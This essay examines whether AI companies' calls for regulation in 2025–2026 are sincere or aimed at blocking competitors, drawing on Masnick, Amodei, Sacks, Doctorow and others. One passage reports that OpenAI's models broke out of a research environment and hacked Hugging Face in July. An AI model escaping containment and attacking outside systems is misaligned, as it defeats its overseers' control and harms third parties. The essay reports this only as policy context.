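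Nolan also reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models because they are "government-approved". Something similar happened under the GDPR, when websites stayed with Google and Facebook. An exemption could then hurt the companies it spares. Some companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model. But Nolan gives no example of a customer who switched, and she also reports the opposite view, that the exemption helps companies trying to catch up. The closed laboratories' losses in the months after June are much better documented than those of small firms.

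The exemption should not be credited to startups. Nvidia and Meta, which both publish open models, were at the August briefing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before. The exemption also may not last. Officials told the industry that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. They would have a security reason to do so, since the open models Washington worries about most come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Any high threshold has this weakness, because it exempts developers behind the leaders only until someone decides that they are dangerous too.

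Secrecy was the least popular part of the framework. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that the government might have good reasons to classify the benchmark but had "no good reason to hide how the program works". The distinction is useful because publishing the test questions could help a company prepare its model to pass, while publishing the threshold would mainly tell companies whether they had to take part. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing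 AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Masnick on the White House framework

Masnick mainly criticized the secrecy in *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad*, published in Techdirt on 6 August 2026. He thought the process was less about innovation or the public than about which companies could set up "regulatory moats", and he suggested that the White House was hiding the rules because they would show whom it had allowed to write them. He offers no direct evidence of that, but he quotes a news report that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to tighten restrictions and so cement their lead. The executives responded by quietly building a case for open models. If this is accurate, large companies were lobbying on both sides, and the framework's exemption suggests that the defenders of open models prevailed, at least in this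 case.

Masnick also calls the framework "significantly worse" for small technology companies than the Biden administration's. He mentions that it reportedly excludes open models, but doesn't consider how much that exclusion might help the developers he defended in 2023. His complaint about secrecy is stronger, because a small company can't challenge or prepare for a rule it hasn't seen.

Masnick describes the Biden administration's 2023 plan as "more or less" the same one, carried out in a "thoughtful and careful manner". So he doesn't reject all government review of AI models, though his post on Altman might suggest he does. The two positions are compatible because Biden's order, which Trump revoked soon after returning to office, required companies to test their models and share the results, and they can do that without waiting for a licence. But testing costs money under either system,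 and Masnick doesn't explain why startups could afford Biden's version when he had called the compliance costs of Altman's "impossible to meet".

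## Whether AI companies ask for rules in order to block competitors

Masnick inferred Altman's motive from a single hearing, but since then OpenAI has taken positions on real bills.

If OpenAI wanted to block competitors, it would likely have kept asking for licences, especially when cheap competitors were catching up, and resisted open-weight models. If it sincerely feared its own technology, it would likely have accepted rules that hurt it at least as much as its rivals, and kept asking for them after politicians lost interest. An opportunistic company would have asked for rules when officials wanted to hear that, and for freedom when they didn't. A company can have all three motives at once. Because almost any record can look opportunistic in hindsight, opportunism should be used to explain only the changes of position that the other two motives can't.

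### OpenAI's positions from 2022 to 2025

OpenAI was lobbying against strict rules in Europe before Altman asked for them in Washington. The European Union was drafting its AI Act, which puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems. In a 2022 white paper, which TIME published in June 2023, OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. On 24 May 2023, eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't, a threat he withdrew within days.

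In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author that it would slow innovation and that the federal government, not individual states, should regulate the most advanced models. OpenAI's opposition doesn't fit well with Masnick's theory, which named open-source developers as the competitors Altman feared. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it exempted almost every startup, but it would have made it very hard for a company like Meta to release its best models openly. A company trying to block open-source competitors therefore had a reason to support it. A company afraid of its own models also had a reason to support it, since the bill demanded less than the licence Altman had proposed. Kwon's preference for federal law could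 explain the opposition under either motive, provided OpenAI then pressed for a federal law.

In March 2025, OpenAI urged the Trump administration to override state AI laws and asked for a voluntary federal scheme, Meyer (2025) reported in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*. At the time, 741 AI bills were pending in the states. Under the scheme, companies would deal with the federal government through a single "front door", and the prospect of government contracts would encourage them to join. If compliance costs protect incumbents, as Masnick argues, hundreds of different state laws would have protected OpenAI well, because it could afford lawyers in every state, yet it wanted those laws overridden.

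Two months earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's best. If OpenAI had wanted licences in order to block competitors, it should have pressed hardest for them then. It did seek another kind of protection. In the same submission, it called DeepSeek state-controlled and proposed that America's closest allies ban Chinese models that created security risks. So OpenAI was willing to use policy against a competitor, but a ban on Chinese models would not have restricted American startups.

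Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing about the race with China. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, noted that Altman did not mention AI safety in his testimony, though he had done so dozens of times in 2023. He now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee, asked about requiring companies to get government approval in advance, and Altman said that would be "disastrous". Two years earlier, he had told Lindsey Graham that the government should license AI tools as it licenses nuclear power plants.

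Neither a wish to block competitors nor sincere fear of AI explains this reversal well, because both reasons for wanting a licence should have grown as open competitors became stronger and models became more capable. The politics had changed, though, because senators wanted rules in 2023 but mostly wanted to beat China by 2025. Altman could say in his defence that Cruz was describing something more burdensome than the licence he had proposed, which was for future systems, but "disastrous" is still a strong word for a similar idea.

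### The open-weights letter

In the summer of 2026 another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the best American ones, and officials in Washington considered restricting such models. On 22 July Axios ran the headline *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The same article reported that OpenAI had just endorsed a weaker version of a Massachusetts safety bill than the one Anthropic supported. The version Anthropic supported required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply.

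Two days later a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Masnick credits Nvidia with organizing it, but Willison (2026) credits Microsoft in *Open letters about AI development*. By early August it had 235 signatories. The letter argues that open weights strengthen competition and let customers keep control of their data, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. It also defends distillation as a widely used technique that policymakers should not confuse with misappropriation.

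OpenAI and Google did not sign the letter at first but added their names over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Masnick says they reconsidered after their absence became the focus of coverage.

OpenAI's signature is better evidence that it cared about public opinion than that it was committed to open models, because signing required little of the company and came only after criticism. Still, a company determined to suppress open models would not have signed, and OpenAI had released open-weight models of its own in August 2025. On the record up to that July, opportunism explains OpenAI's behaviour better than Masnick's theory does. Masnick may still have been right about what Altman wanted in May 2023, but if so, OpenAI did not pursue it for long.

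### Amodei's case for testing and a crackdown on distillation

Anthropic never signed, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a statement the company published on 27 July. He said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". A ban on American businesses using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, he wrote, "but that has never been my goal".

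He worried most that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or to repress its own people. Whether the developer publishes the weights doesn't matter for that danger, because the most dangerous model might be one that a company trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army. He also worried that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems, meaning they might act against their developers' intentions. He thought open-weight models could be riskier here, because their developers can't monitor how people use them or withdraw them after release.

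Amodei supported three measures:

1. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stop smugglers from supplying them.
2. It should crack down on "industrial-scale distillation", which he said lets Chinese companies come within a few months of the American leaders despite having fewer chips.
3. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release.

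He expected the first two to help mainly with the danger from authoritarian states, and testing to help with misuse and misalignment. He spoke well of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, and he wanted tests to settle whether open models were more dangerous. He added that testing would be effective only if it were global and China agreed to it, which he thought possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

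### Masnick's objection

Masnick replied two days later in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). He agreed that the United States shouldn't ban open models and accepted that not everything on Amodei's list would hold back competitors. But he thought Amodei's demand for testing revealed his motive for wanting a crackdown on distillation. A test finds a dangerous ability however the model acquired it, so once every capable model has to pass one, the crackdown "adds nothing on safety". Masnick concluded that its only remaining purpose was to "kneecap cheaper competition".

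The argument would work if misuse were the only danger. But Amodei opposed distillation because he thought it would give China's government more powerful AI, and American testers can't evaluate a model that its developer never submits. Masnick quotes Amodei's explanation but treats the worry about China mostly as prejudice. He points out that people who run a Chinese model themselves can adjust it to remove the Communist Party's influence. Those adjustments address bias in the model's answers but don't prevent an army from using its own copy.

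Masnick is right about the effect, though. Distillation lets rivals sell cheaper products partly by learning from Anthropic's, so stopping it would help Anthropic whatever Amodei intended. Amodei admits that a ban on Chinese models would protect American companies, but he doesn't say the same of his own proposal. Anthropic had also complained to a Senate committee that the Chinese company Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation campaign against it, so it was asking for action against companies it said had harmed it.

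The wording of the rule would be better evidence of Anthropic's motives than Amodei's denial. His argument supports a rule against operations backed by an authoritarian state, but not one that stops a startup in Ohio or Berlin from distilling Claude. If Anthropic lobbied for a rule that covered those startups too, Masnick's explanation would become much more likely.

Masnick also doubts that Kimi K3 owed much to Anthropic's Fable 5, because people he spoke to didn't see how Kimi's makers could have distilled a model that had been available so briefly. If distillation contributes little to Chinese models, Amodei's security case for the crackdown is weaker, but so is the commercial motive that Masnick attributes to him, because the crackdown would do little harm to Anthropic's rivals.

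Masnick's objection to mandatory testing is stronger. In the Techdirt post, he accepts that safety testing is important and that the reasons for it are legitimate, but warns that a legal mandate can turn into expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can manage. This is a more careful version of what he wrote about Altman, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motive. He doesn't discuss the exemption for less capable models, which would address part of his concern for as long as it lasted.

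Masnick thinks Amodei is "protesting too much" when he denies wanting protection from competition. The denial can't be evidence of a motive, because silence would have looked suspicious too. Anthropic's refusal to publish any weights is consistent with wanting to block competitors, but also with Amodei's stated fear that released weights can't be taken back. Opportunism doesn't explain Anthropic's behavior well here, because signing the letter would have ended the criticism, as it did for OpenAI and Google, and Amodei instead defended an unpopular position.

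Masnick doesn't always assume the worst about Anthropic. In a 20 August Techdirt post tagged *eu ai act*, he criticized the EU's rule on watermarking AI-generated text. He thought Anthropic's compliance looked broader than the law required, but found the company's reasons "more understandable than some of its critics suggest".

### Sacks, Doctorow and a reply

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, was the most prominent person to make Masnick's charge in 2026. In August he said that Amodei was using fear to get rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. He said an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers, and that companies would wait in long queues for approval while China went ahead. Sacks and Amodei were arguing partly over a story from the investor Gavin Baker, who had heard that Amodei said Anthropic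 might one day be the only private company in the world. The story was hearsay, and an Anthropic executive called it "complete and utter nonsense".

Amodei answered that Anthropic tried to write proposals that slowed the leading companies and gave smaller ones an advantage, often by exempting firms whose revenue or spending on training fell below a threshold. Kahn (2026) sided with him on regulation in a Fortune column, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Kahn conceded that big restaurant chains find it easier than small restaurants to comply with food safety rules. But he argued that the public is better off with the rules, and that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite regulating them. He also thought regulation was not the main reason the car industry has few companies, and pointed out that China already has stricter laws than the United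 States on labelling AI-generated content.

Kahn's reply is a good answer to the claim that regulation must destroy competition. It is less useful for predicting what would happen in AI, because a restaurant can open with a kitchen and a modest permit, while a startup waiting for permission to sell a large model still has to pay for the computers it trained on. Kahn argues that a rule can be worth having even if it helps large companies, and he doesn't try to show what Amodei wants.

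In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (Doctorow, 2026), the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow argues instead that the leading companies mainly want to stop competing with each other. Customers can easily switch chatbots, so each new model takes customers from the last one and forces every company to spend more on the next. Agreeing to stop would break antitrust law and leave the market to Chinese open models that were only four months behind. Doctorow argues that fear of superintelligence might persuade governments to solve both problems.

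Doctorow's theory explains why the leaders would want a slowdown that binds themselves, which Masnick's doesn't. It also has some support in what the companies say. In *Our principles*, OpenAI expects periods in which it will have to work with governments and other AI developers to solve safety problems before going further. But a company sincerely worried about safety would also want a joint slowdown, because stopping alone would let its rivals overtake it. Doctorow's theory has more trouble explaining why a company would slow down before its rivals agree to.

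### The appeals of 2026

By the autumn, the leading companies were asking for that kind of joint slowdown. In late July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. His company is much smaller than OpenAI, and rules meant to block competitors would keep out companies like his, so self-interest doesn't explain his signature well.

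*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of Amodei publishing his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Later that month they signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Several of them appealed again on 30 November, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call from Britain's prime minister for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said in an interview that week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

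OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. Altman had also asked for proof of safety at the Senate hearing three and a half years earlier. In a short commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) dismissed the statement as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

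Politics could explain this second reversal too, since by then the White House was reviewing new models before their release. But unlike in 2025, the evidence of danger had also changed. In July OpenAI's models had broken out of a research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and Kahn reported in August that some of its largest training runs were still on hold. Pausing training is a bigger sacrifice for a company than making a statement, though OpenAI may have felt it had little choice after such an incident.

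Amodei (2026) proposed the most extensive rules, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law he outlined would require risk assessments, testing, audits and outside evaluators inside the laboratories. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and he suggested giving the government the power to block training or releases. That power would bring the law close to a licensing regime for the leading companies. Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture, this time citing the cost to makers of small custom models. The blogger Taegan Goddard voiced the same suspicion in Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) but offered no evidence.

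Support for audits doesn't help much in judging Amodei's motive, because a company might accept the expense out of sincerity or because it expected the expense to ruin its rivals. His position on lawsuits is more informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that AI companies should be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying a safety law should not protect them. Liability tends to grow with the number of people who use a product, and lawyers prefer to sue companies that can pay, so liability burdens Anthropic more than a fixed fee would. The waiting period would also burden the leading companies most. Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws, the opposite of what OpenAI had requested in 2025.

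### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic had also acted on its own. Amodei disclosed that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees moved to safety work.

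A delay at one company may do little to slow AI down while its rivals carry on, but that company can still lose weeks of its lead. Judging Anthropic's motive depends on the size of its sacrifice, which is how much business it loses by having its next model later.

Investors didn't seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's price is a rough guide, particularly for a company that had been public for less than two weeks, but it suggests that shareholders thought the delay would cost little or that the proposed law would be good for business. Anthropic also adopted only a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve the next, though it wanted the law to impose 60 to 90 days on everyone. That choice is consistent with either a fear of falling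 behind less careful rivals or a desire to get credit for restraint while giving up less.
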